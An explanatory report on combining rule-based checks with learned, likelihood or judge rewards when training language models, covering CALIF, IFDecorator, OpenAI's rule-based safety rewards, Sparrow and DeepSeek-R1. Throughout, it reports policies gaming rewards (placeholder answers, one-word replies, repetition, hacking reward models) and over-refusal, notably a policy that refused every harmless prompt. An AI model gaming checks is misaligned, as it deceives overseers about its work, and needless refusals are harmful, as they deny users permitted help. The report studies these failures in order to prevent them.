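| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | AdvancedIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 26.98 | 4.51 | 28.3 |
| Checks alone | 44.93 | 2.96 | 27.6 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 | 31.8 |

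CALIF raised constraint satisfaction less than half as much as training on checks alone did. Some of the missing gain was probably not worth having, since an answer like "config" counts as satisfying the constraint. On AdvancedIF, where an answer has to get everything right, training on checks alone gained nothing on average, while CALIF gained 3.5 points. Across the three benchmarks with written criteria, CALIF beat training on checks alone in 41 of 45 comparisons. The four exceptions all concerned format and length, which most resemble the training constraints.

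One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The original Qwen3-1.7B defined all four but left out the "!?!?" bullets, and received a quality rating of 5. After training on checks alone, the model wrote the four names with the right bullets but no definitions, and received a 1. After training with CALIF, it wrote all four definitions with the right bullets and received a 6.

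CALIF mostly preserves quality and does not raise it much. For example, Tülu 3 8B scored 58.89 on ComplexBench's measure of usefulness and factual accuracy before training and 58.60 after. This is because both limits come from the original model's answers. If the original model answers a request badly, CALIF will reward answers that are about as bad.

### How the policy gamed a plain likelihood bonus

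Yoon and colleagues also tried rewarding probability without limits by adding $0.1 \times e^{\ell}$ to the reward of any answer that passed a check. The table compares this method with CALIF and with versions of CALIF that lacked one limit, all on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Log-probability per token | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
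| Checks alone | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Plain likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

With the plain bonus, the policy learned to repeat itself. The share of distinct pairs of neighbouring tokens in its answers fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Answers became more than three times as long, and their quality fell below that of the policy trained on checks alone. The averages imply that repetition raised the probability of a typical token from 22% to 51%, which adds only about 0.03 to the bonus. But repetition is easy to learn, and GRPO enlarges small differences between answers that pass the same checks.

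Removing the lower limit let unnatural answers earn the bonus too, so filler could earn the same reward as a real explanation. The policy again wrote very short answers, and their quality rating was the same as under checks alone. Removing the upper limit did less harm, though answers became longer and quality fell by about half a point.

Each limit is noisy because it depends on a single answer drawn at random. At the start of training, about half of the policy's answers should fall below $\ell_0$, because $\ell_0$ is the score of a random answer from the same model. To test whether this noise matters, Yoon and colleagues drew eight answers of each kind and used the uncertainty in their average scores to set a narrower region and a wider one. Quality was 4.04 with the narrower region and 4.00 with the wider one, and constraint satisfaction changed by less than two points, so precise limits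 seem unnecessary.

### Why a stronger KL penalty was not enough

Strengthening the KL penalty is a simpler way to keep answers natural, but it improved constraint following less than CALIF did in the experiments described earlier. The penalty that kept Qwen3-1.7B's quality at its original level raised constraint satisfaction only slightly, to 23.00. CALIF preserved quality equally well and reached 28.78.

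The KL penalty applies to every departure from the reference model, including the changes the policy needs to make to obey a constraint. CALIF does not penalize changes that leave the answer a natural reply to the request, and it also raised constraint satisfaction and largely kept quality when Yoon and colleagues removed the KL penalty.

### Replacing the likelihood with a judge

Asking a language model to rate each answer is a more direct way to reward quality. Yoon and colleagues tested this by giving an answer the same bonus of 0.1 if it passed at least one check and the judge rated it above that judge's average for the training data. The judge was either the original version of the policy or a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column shows how often an answer met all of its constraints on FollowBench, another benchmark judged by a language model.

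| Model and source of the bonus | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | AdvancedIF | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 | 32.92 | 67.88 |
| Tülu 3 8B, itself as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 | 30.18 | 60.28 |
| Tülu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 | 28.94 | 63.26 |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking, CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 | 46.19 | 70.35 |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking, itself as judge | 39.33 | 5.23 | 44.20 | 69.96 |
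| Qwen3-4B with thinking, larger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 | 46.93 | 66.05 |

The larger judge produced the highest response quality for both models, while CALIF produced the highest constraint satisfaction. Across these benchmarks and ComplexBench, CALIF came first on 10 of 11 measures for Tülu 3 and 7 of 11 for Qwen3-4B. The judges' benefits did not always carry over to other tests. Both judge-based runs left Tülu 3 below the 65.27 it had scored on FollowBench before training. Judges also use more compute than CALIF because they have to write a verdict on every answer, while CALIF needs at most one extra pass through a model already in memory.

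The advantage in response quality is hard to interpret because the training judges and the final evaluation used the same prompt. The policies were therefore trained to meet the same definition of quality they were tested on, even though a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the final rating.

Language-model judges also have biases that a shared prompt doesn't explain. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) describes how they tend to score longer answers higher even when the extra text adds nothing. This bias could exaggerate CALIF's lead over checks alone, because CALIF's answers were much longer. It can't explain the whole lead, though, because the plain likelihood bonus produced repetitive answers three times as long as CALIF's, and they were rated only 1.91.

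Judges also tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. The effect was no weaker without a rubric, and hiding which model had written each answer did little to reduce it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found similar favouritism towards models trained on data from a model related to the judge, and the effect was stronger when the relationship was closer. A policy trained on one judge's preferences may therefore score higher with a similar judge without giving better answers. Comparisons between mixed rewards are more convincing when the training judge and the final judge come from different model families, and when example answers show the difference plainly, as the musical definitions do.

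### Checking that the answer serves the request

A judge can also assess something narrower than an answer's overall quality. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the title of a blog post inside double angle brackets. A policy can satisfy a check for the brackets by returning the placeholder "<<title>>". The paper's intent check uses a language model to work out what the user wanted and decide whether the answer provides it. The reward is 1 if the answer passes this check, all the code checks and all the criteria for matters such as style, and 0 otherwise.

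A strict gate of this kind gives the model nothing to learn from when every answer to a prompt fails. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by selecting prompts by difficulty. One model adds constraints to an instruction, another tries several times to follow it, and the instruction goes into the training set only if a suitable share of the attempts succeed. Training on the resulting set of only 3,625 prompts raised the IFEval score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.64 to 83.73. Without the selection by difficulty, the score rose to 79.11.

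Trap instructions test for cheating by inviting known tricks, such as copying a placeholder, filling a list with dummy entries or repeating a word to reach a required count. Code checks the policy's answers for these tricks. The results of these "trip wires" never enter the reward, so training does not reward the policy for evading them.

With the intent check, the share of traps that caught the policy cheating fell from 14.53% to 7.60%. When Guo and colleagues trained on code checks alone, the share peaked at 65.74%. It stayed high when they added a KL penalty without the intent check, which agrees with the results for CALIF. One version without the intent check scored 90.0% on IFEval, compared with 87.43% for their best complete model, so a developer who looked only at IFEval would have picked the policy that cheated more.

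Other abilities hardly changed. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over 12 general benchmarks went from 66.95 to 67.18, and its rating on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, went from 8.39 to 8.42. These results used a 32-billion-parameter judge. When the small model served as its own judge, it still reached 81.89 on IFEval, but its general average fell to 64.70.

The trip wires count only tricks that somebody anticipated. They miss the one-word answer "config", which copies no placeholder, fills no list and repeats nothing. A low trip-wire rate is therefore weaker evidence of no gaming than a high rate is of gaming. The MT-Bench rating is better evidence that answers stayed useful than the general benchmarks are, because those include tests of knowledge and mathematics, where scores fell little even in Pyatkin and colleagues' run on checks alone.

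### Preferences first, then rules

*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains on soft and hard constraints in separate stages instead of combining their scores. In the first stage, the model learns soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, from preferences. Each instruction is paired with one answer that meets the soft constraints and three that don't. A language model wrote those three by answering altered instructions, with half of the soft constraints missing, all of them missing, or all of them reversed. The second stage uses GRPO with code checks for hard constraints, and the reward is the share of checks that an answer passes.

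The table shows results for Tülu 3 SFT, the version of Tülu 3 without preference training. The CFBench column gives the percentage of prompts on which the model met every constraint.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 68.3 | 22.1 | 29 |
| Preference stage only | 80.1 | 35.0 | 33 |
| Rule stage only | 85.1 | 42.2 | 33 |
| Both stages | 90.4 | 50.3 | 35 |

Both stages helped, and using both worked better than using either alone. Hong and colleagues also tested the policy that Peng and colleagues had trained from the same model with VerIF, which averages code checks and a judge's verdicts into a single reward. That policy scored 84.5 on IFEval but only 23.5 on IFBench. The training data differed, so the gap between the two policies can't be attributed to the use of stages.

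A fairer test used the same data for every method, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Running both stages on all the constraints gave 84.5 on IFEval and 41.1 on IFBench. Using the preference stage only for soft constraints and the rule stage only for hard ones raised the scores to 87.0 and 44.2.

Hong and colleagues conclude that their method does not sacrifice quality, because MT-Bench ratings rose from 6.3 to 7.1 for Tülu 3 and from 7.4 to 7.5 for Qwen. But these figures compare the model before both stages with the model after both, so a gain in the preference stage could hide a loss in the rule stage. Pyatkin and colleagues' run on checks alone would also look like a success by this measure, because the model's final AlpacaEval 2 score was still well above its score from before preference training. A rating taken between the two stages would show whether the rule stage lowered quality.

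The other results also need some caution. Hong and colleagues ran each experiment once and used IFEval to choose which checkpoint to keep, which may have inflated the IFEval scores. GPT-4.1 helped write the English training data and also judged CFBench, the kind of relationship *Preference Leakage* warns about. Hong and colleagues reply that the gains on CFBench were no larger than those on the benchmarks scored by code.

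### Adding rules to a learned reward

Developers can also start from a learned reward and add rules to slow its over-optimisation. In *AutoRule*, Wang and Xiong (2025) had DeepSeek-R1 derive these rules from preference data. The model explained why one answer was better in each of 256 pairs, extracted general rules from its reasoning, and merged the duplicates, which left 1% to 2% of the original number. One rule is to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. The rules describe good answers in general rather than a particular user's constraints, so the experiment does not measure constraint satisfaction.

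During training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct decided whether each answer met each rule. Apart from a KL penalty, the reward was

$$R = S + 10F - 7.5$$

where $S$ is the learned reward model's score and $F$ is the share of rules that the answer met. The −7.5 is the same for every answer, so it doesn't affect GRPO's advantages. The 10 makes each additional tenth of the rules worth one point of learned score. Wang and Xiong sampled only two answers per prompt, so GRPO gives them equal and opposite advantages, and the reward merely decides which one wins. Suppose one answer leads by two points on the learned score but meets 50% of the rules, while the other meets 80%. The second answer wins by one point.

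The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The UltraFeedback column is the win rate against the starting model on prompts like those used in training, and the AlpacaEval 2 column is the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Reward | UltraFeedback | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 75.9 | 15.1 | 7.68 |
| Learned reward with a length penalty | 76.1 | 16.2 | 7.29 |
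| Learned reward, settings tuned to control length | 75.9 | 16.8 | 7.40 |
| Learned reward and rules | 77.2 | 21.6 | 7.85 |

Wang and Xiong then trained for twice as long to see which policies would deteriorate. After step 52, the UltraFeedback win rate began to fall for the plain learned reward and for the version with a length penalty. It held up for the policy trained with rules and for the one with tuned settings, which used no rules. The tuning consisted mainly of a KL penalty five times as heavy and a lower learning rate, so that policy probably held up because it drifted more slowly. The policy trained with rules held up without either change and stayed about 5 points ahead of the tuned one on AlpacaEval 2. But these tests used only 128 prompts, so 5 points corresponds to about six prompts. Two passes through the data are also too few to tell whether the rules prevent the decline or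 only postpone it.

Much of the benefit may come from how the reward treats length. Wang and Xiong instructed the verifier to accept an answer only if it satisfied the rule and was concise, so a long-winded answer could fail every rule at once. When they dropped both the conciseness requirement and the scaling by 10, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 14.5%. When they dropped only one of them, it was 16.5%. Neither was better than the 16.8% of the tuned policy without rules. Penalising length directly had not produced the full gain either, so the rules seem to have helped only when answers were also required to be concise and the rules had enough weight to compete with the learned score.

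## Rules added to a preference model for safety

Unlike AutoRule's general rules, rules for safety have to depend on the request. A chatbot should refuse to explain how to build a bomb but should answer a question about stealing a base in baseball. A policy can get the maximum reward by refusing both requests if the reward measures only whether the output is safe, while a reward that measures only helpfulness encourages it to answer both.

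*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest published account of combining rule-based and learned rewards. OpenAI added a score from a set of LLM-graded rules to the score of a learned reward model. It has since changed its approach.

### Sparrow

An earlier system, DeepMind's Sparrow, relied on people to judge whether it had broken each rule. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for this chatbot, such as "Do not offer financial advice". In one task, raters picked the best of several replies. In another, they received a single rule, tried to make Sparrow break it and reported whether they had succeeded.

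One reward model learned to predict the preferred reply, and a second learned to estimate the probability that Sparrow had broken a given rule. The training reward was the sum of the preference score, the average rule score, and code checks for validity and conciseness. Because the two models' scores had different ranges, Glaese and colleagues normalised each model's scores separately before adding them, much as GDPO does within each group of answers.

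Training on the preference score alone made people like the replies far more, but it also made the chatbot break more rules. Adding the rule score reduced the violations, and adding adversarial conversations to the training prompts reduced them further. When people tried to make the final version break a particular rule, it broke that rule in 8% of conversations. It did not improve on some rules, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice, possibly because many of the raters who chose between replies had never worked with the rules. They may have unknowingly preferred replies that broke them, and the two rewards would then have conflicted.

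### A reward model that led to constant refusals

Mu and colleagues trained a reward model on human safety data to compare with their own method. Annotators who knew OpenAI's policy collected four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7. For a harmful request, a brief refusal earned a 7 and an answer with forbidden content earned a 1. The researchers added these ratings to a much larger set of ordinary helpfulness comparisons. The language model they trained with this reward model scored perfectly on safety, but it refused every harmless prompt in the test set.

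The cause was a gap in the data, because OpenAI had asked the annotators for varied answers but had not said how often to include a needless refusal. Only a third of the data for harmless prompts contained one, so there were three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. The reward model learned to score a refusal of a harmless request almost as high as a helpful answer. A policy that refused everything therefore lost very little on harmless prompts and scored well on harmful ones.

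The safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet this imbalance still ruined the policy. Mu and colleagues corrected the imbalance by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. They used the reward model trained on the corrected data in all later comparisons.

Written rules can also guide the labelling. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, select five rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of answers, favouring rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the answers differ most. A language model scores both answers on those rules, and the answer with the higher average is labelled as better. A reward model trained on these labels ranked first for safety on the RewardBench benchmark in January 2025. But it still had to learn the desired behaviour from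 examples, so a gap in the examples could cause the same kind of failure. Mu and colleagues avoid this step by applying their rules directly to each answer during reinforcement learning.

### From propositions to a reward

OpenAI's policy divides requests into three types. The model should respond to a request for criminal advice with a hard refusal, which is a short apology and a statement that it can't help. It should respond to a message about self-harm with a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's feelings and encourages them to seek help. It should answer a harmless request, even one that mentions a dangerous subject.

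Mu and colleagues break the policy down into 21 propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". They found that language models judge narrow statements like these more accurately than they apply a long policy. For each proposition, the grader reads the prompt and the answer and replies yes or no. The probabilities it gives to those two words are used to calculate the estimated probability that the proposition is true.

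The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_{i} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

Here $R_{\text{helpful}}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the grader's probability for proposition $i$, and $w_i$ is that proposition's weight. The sum also includes the probabilities of five broader classes, such as an ideal answer or one with minor faults of style. The sum therefore has 20 terms for a hard refusal, 23 for a soft refusal and 18 for a harmless request.

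The weights come from examples. For each prompt, a language model writes four answers of known quality. For a harmful request, these are an ideal refusal, two refusals with faults and one answer with forbidden content. The policy determines their order, and the fitting procedure looks for weights that reproduce it by minimising a hinge loss:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(a,b)} \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(p,b) - R_{\text{total}}(p,a)\big)$$

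The sum covers all $N$ pairs in which answer $a$ should rank above answer $b$. A pair contributes nothing once $a$ scores at least one point higher than $b$.

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and we evaluate three answers using only three propositions. The first answer is a brief, polite refusal, the second refuses but calls the request reprehensible, and the third gives instructions. The numbers in the table are invented, as are the propositions' weights of +1, −2 and −4.

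| | Brief refusal | Judgmental refusal | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a refusal with an apology | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Probability of judgmental language | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Probability of disallowed content | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.00 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Rule reward | 0.90 | −0.89 | −3.96 |
| Total | 1.90 | 0.61 | −0.96 |

The helpfulness score alone ranks the answers in the reverse of the correct order. With all the weights at zero, the three pairs have losses of 1.5, 3 and 2.5. With the weights above, each answer scores more than one point above the next, so the loss is zero.

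Making the weights any larger than this does not reduce the hinge loss, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss always falls a little further as the gap between two answers grows. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, says that the rules should enforce the safety policy without changing the final reward more than necessary. The helpfulness model can then still influence writing style, for example. But the final reward is a weighted sum, so a high enough learned score can outweigh the rules, and the fitted weights ensure the right order only for answers like those in the fitting data.

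The method needs little human labelling. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions, whereas Sparrow needed more than 14,000 annotated conversations. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop and needs only about 300 prompts for each type of request. But the rules work only if the system correctly identifies which type of response a prompt calls for. Human labellers agreed with OpenAI's automatic labels on 85% of the prompts those labels marked as harmless. On the rest, the rules may have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

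### Results

The main experiment compared three policies of about GPT-4's size. The first was trained on helpfulness alone, the second on helpfulness and the corrected human safety data, and the third on helpfulness and the rules. Members of the research team rated the policies' answers without knowing which policy had produced each one. The last column gives F1, here the harmonic mean of the other two percentages.

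| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.64% | 98.13% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.00% | 84.70% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.27% | 97.01% | 97.1 |

The rules prevented more than half of the unsafe answers while adding few needless refusals. Even with the corrected data, the policy trained on human ratings refused to discuss the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, though the other two policies answered the question. All three scored similarly on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

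The percentages and their error margins are consistent with fairly small counts of 21, 0 and 9 unsafe answers out of 330, and 5, 41 and 8 refusals of 268 harmless requests. The rules' lead of 1.3 points in F1 over helpfulness alone is slightly larger than its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Their lead over the human data is much less likely to be due to chance.

Most of the prompts were harmless, which makes all three policies look safer than they were on harmful requests. Mu and colleagues also tested the policies on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. Two safety classifiers rated 74% and 86% of the helpfulness-only policy's answers as safe, about 99% of those from the policy with human data, and 95% to 96% of those from the policy with rules.

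F1 weights both kinds of error equally, which is a value judgement. Compared with the human data, the rules led to 9 more unsafe answers and 33 fewer needless refusals. A developer who considers an unsafe answer more than about 3.7 times as bad as a needless refusal would choose the policy trained on human data. The right choice also depends on how common harmful requests are in real use and how much harm the unsafe answers could do.

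An automated evaluation on OpenAI's internal prompts gave F1 scores of 92.1, 91.1 and 94.4, in the same order as the table. It used new prompts and none of the fitted weights, but it relied on the same propositions as the training reward. The human ratings and outside classifiers are better evidence, because this evaluation could have missed a policy that had learned to exploit one of the grader's errors, as policies did in the rubric experiments.

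### Which parts mattered

Further experiments used the automated evaluation to test a smaller policy, trained with about 0.5% of the large one's computing power. Mu and colleagues seem to have swapped the column labels for safety and needless refusals in most rows of their appendix, so this report's table assigns the figures to match their main text. The last column shows how often the policy refused harmful requests in the ideal style.

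| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Helpfulness and rules | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules alone on safety prompts | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Hand-set rule weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Hand-set rule weights, times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
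| Human safety data and rules | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Outdated safety data | 96.8% | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| Outdated safety data and rules | 97.9% | 90.8% | 75.2% |

Removing the helpfulness score from the safety-related prompts made little difference. One reason may be that the rules for harmless requests already include a proposition about giving a complete and accurate answer. These measures also can't detect a drop in answer quality, since a dull or muddled reply to a harmless question still counts as not refusing.

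The hand-set weights gave an ideal answer 1 point, an answer with minor style faults a third of a point, and an answer with forbidden content −1. Differences in the helpfulness score could easily outweigh the gap of two thirds of a point between the first two, which probably explains why so few refusals had the ideal style. Multiplying the weights by ten corrected most of the style problem and brought safety close to the level reached with human data, but the policy refused harmless requests more often. The fitted weights gave the best style and the fewest needless refusals of the three settings, but also the lowest safety.

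Adding the rules to an over-cautious reward model trained on human data raised the share of harmless requests that the policy answered by 16 points but lowered safety by 3 points. Adding them to a reward model trained on outdated safety data improved both measures. Developers can therefore use rules to correct a known fault in a reward model without collecting new preferences.

The largest grader judged 93.6% of the hand-labelled propositions correctly, and the smallest only 43.8%. With smaller graders, the policy stayed about as safe but refused more harmless requests, probably because the reward still favoured refusing harmful requests but often failed to penalise needless refusals. Mu and colleagues counted how often the total reward ranked a flawed answer above the ideal one. With the smallest grader, this happened in 5% of comparisons for requests that called for a hard refusal and 33%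 for harmless requests. With the largest, it happened in 0.3% and 1.5%.

Even with the same reward formula, training on a higher proportion of harmful requests made the policy safer but more likely to refuse harmless ones.

### What developers have done since

OpenAI reported that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini, and planned to use them in later models. The announcement and the paper caution that rules are harder to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. They suggest using rules to enforce specific requirements, such as avoiding slang, and human preferences to judge qualities such as coherence.

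Other developers also combine the two sources. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's reward for safety and helpfulness combined a model trained on human preferences with a language model that graded answers against rubrics. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) uses a safety score for harmful requests and a preference model for harmless ones. This gave a better balance between safety and refusals than using the preference model for both. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) uses a reward like Mu and colleagues' but sets the scores by hand.

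*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares a safety reward used alone with a mixed one. In the first run, Qwen3-4B earned 1 point if a safety classifier classified both its reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. In the second, the reward was a learned helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe answers and −5 for refusals. The table shows results without thinking mode, measured by WildGuard, a different safety classifier.

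| Training | Safe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety reward alone | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Helpfulness with caps | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The caps prevent a high helpfulness score from making up for an unsafe answer, which a weighted sum can't guarantee. But they work only if the classifier labels the answer unsafe. Another judge, Qwen3-235B, rated only 86.5% of the answers from the mixed run safe, compared with 99.7% from the run on safety alone. The refusal rates are also hard to interpret. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, so many of the refusals may have been appropriate.

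OpenAI's own later method, used for GPT-5, multiplies the two scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward as

$$r = h \times s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety, both between 0 and 1. Full instructions for something dangerous might score 1 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal that also suggests safe alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6.

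The 2024 rules required a hard refusal to contain only an apology and a statement of inability, so offering other useful information counted as a fault. A policy could follow these rules perfectly and still give the kind of answer that OpenAI later trained its models to improve on. A more accurate grader would not have fixed this problem, because the specification itself had changed.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They preferred the new model's answer for helpfulness 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The new training also changed the example answers that the model imitated before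 reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show how much of the gain came from multiplying the scores.

OpenAI still tests for this trade-off. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots how safely each model handles harmful requests against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in both respects and was less likely to add judgmental caveats, which Mu and colleagues had covered with a separate proposition. The models differ in many ways besides their safety rewards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward design.

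## Mixed rewards in training reasoning models

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning models uses mathematics and programming problems, where code can check the result. But people also ask these models for advice, stories and explanations, so developers need a way to reward those answers without damaging the models' reasoning.

### Rules alone in R1-Zero

DeepSeek had already divided its rewards by type of prompt when it trained DeepSeek-V3, a chat model released in December 2024. It used rules wherever code could check an answer, because rules are hard to manipulate. For other prompts, such as creative writing, it used a reward model.

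DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from the pretrained version of V3 using only rule-based rewards. A response earned an accuracy reward if its answer matched the known solution or passed the tests, and an equally weighted format reward if it put its reasoning inside the required tags. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies hack them during large-scale training, and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

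Training with the two rules raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. But the model had problems that neither rule measured. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions.

### Preference rewards for the last 400 steps

DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. The pretrained model first learned to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning with rule rewards. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate correct, readable solutions, added examples of writing and other general tasks, and trained the original pretrained model on the combined set of about 800,000 examples. The last stage was 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning with both rule and learned rewards.

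In this last stage, the type of prompt determined the main reward. Rules scored responses to mathematics, programming and logic prompts, while a helpfulness or safety model scored responses to general prompts. The helpfulness model evaluated only the final answer, to limit its influence on the reasoning, while the safety model evaluated the reasoning as well.

For the helpfulness model's training data, DeepSeek had a judge compare each pair of answers four times in randomised order, and kept only pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that winning and losing answers had similar lengths overall. Even so, it used general prompts and preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it had found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

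A figure in the paper's supplement shows that as training continued, the reward from the helpfulness model rose while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, fell. This is indirect evidence of hacking, since the helpfulness model was not meant to measure programming skill. Performance could also have fallen because training on general prompts displaced coding skill. Human ratings of the general answers would test more directly whether those answers got worse as their scores rose.

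The table shows how the model's scores changed from stage to stage. ArenaHard, like AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model to judge open-ended answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 1444 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| R1 after imitating a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 1534 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning with rules | 74.0 | 1687 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
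| R1 after imitating 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 1746 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning with both rewards | 79.8 | 2029 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The stage with only rule-based rewards had mixed effects on open-ended answers, raising AlpacaEval 2 by 5.7 points and lowering ArenaHard by 3.8. It did far less damage than Pyatkin and colleagues saw after training on constraint checks. The final stage improved every score in the table, including the Codeforces rating. But the table has no scores from just before the last 400 steps, so coding performance could have peaked at that point and then fallen.

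The ArenaHard gain is also hard to interpret, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's judging prompt to label the helpfulness model's training pairs. R1 was therefore trained to meet much the same criteria that the benchmark's judge applies. Human votes are better evidence, and in January 2025 R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

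### A rule for the language of the reasoning

To stop R1 from mixing languages, DeepSeek added another rule-based reward, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the answer gains 0.9 points.

A correct answer earns 1 point for accuracy, and the language reward can't exceed 1. So a wrong answer in perfect English can't outscore a correct one in the same format, even if the correct one mixes many languages. When every answer in a group is correct, differences in the language reward can determine which ones GRPO reinforces.

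DeepSeek tested this rule on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. The language of the reasoning stayed consistent with the rule, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, but coding scores were slightly lower with the rule. DeepSeek kept the rule because people prefer reasoning they can read.

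### Adding a reward model to a mathematics checker

R1's training used correctness checks and preference scores on separate prompts. HERO, the banding method from Tao and colleagues, applies both a rule and a reward model to the same mathematics answer, and gives every answer that fails the rule a lower reward than any answer that passes.

One motive for mixing rewards was that rule-based mathematics checkers reject many correct answers. Tao and colleagues built HardVerify-Math, a set of 750 answers to 250 problems whose solutions are hard to check. The best rule accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. At its most lenient setting, a reward model trained for mathematics accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. At the strictest setting they tried, it accepted only 62.4% of the correct answers and 18.1% of the wrong ones. The reward model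 couldn't replace the rule, but it might help to rank answers that the rule rejected.

The other motive was to get a training signal from prompts where every answer passes or every answer fails. A policy with a 90% chance of solving a problem gets all eight answers right 43% of the time.

After a short imitation stage, Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. The table shows average accuracy on four test sets whose answers code can check and on two whose answers need a language-model judge.

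| Training problems | Reward | Checkable tests | Hard-to-check tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Before reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 47.1 |
| Checkable | Reward model | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Checkable | Rule | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| Checkable | HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Reward model | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| Hard to check | Rule | 47.4 | 54.2 |
| Hard to check | HERO | 56.8 | 56.5 |
| Half of each | Reward model | 55.1 | 54.0 |
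| Half of each | Rule | 56.1 | 58.9 |
| Half of each | HERO | 58.8 | 64.1 |

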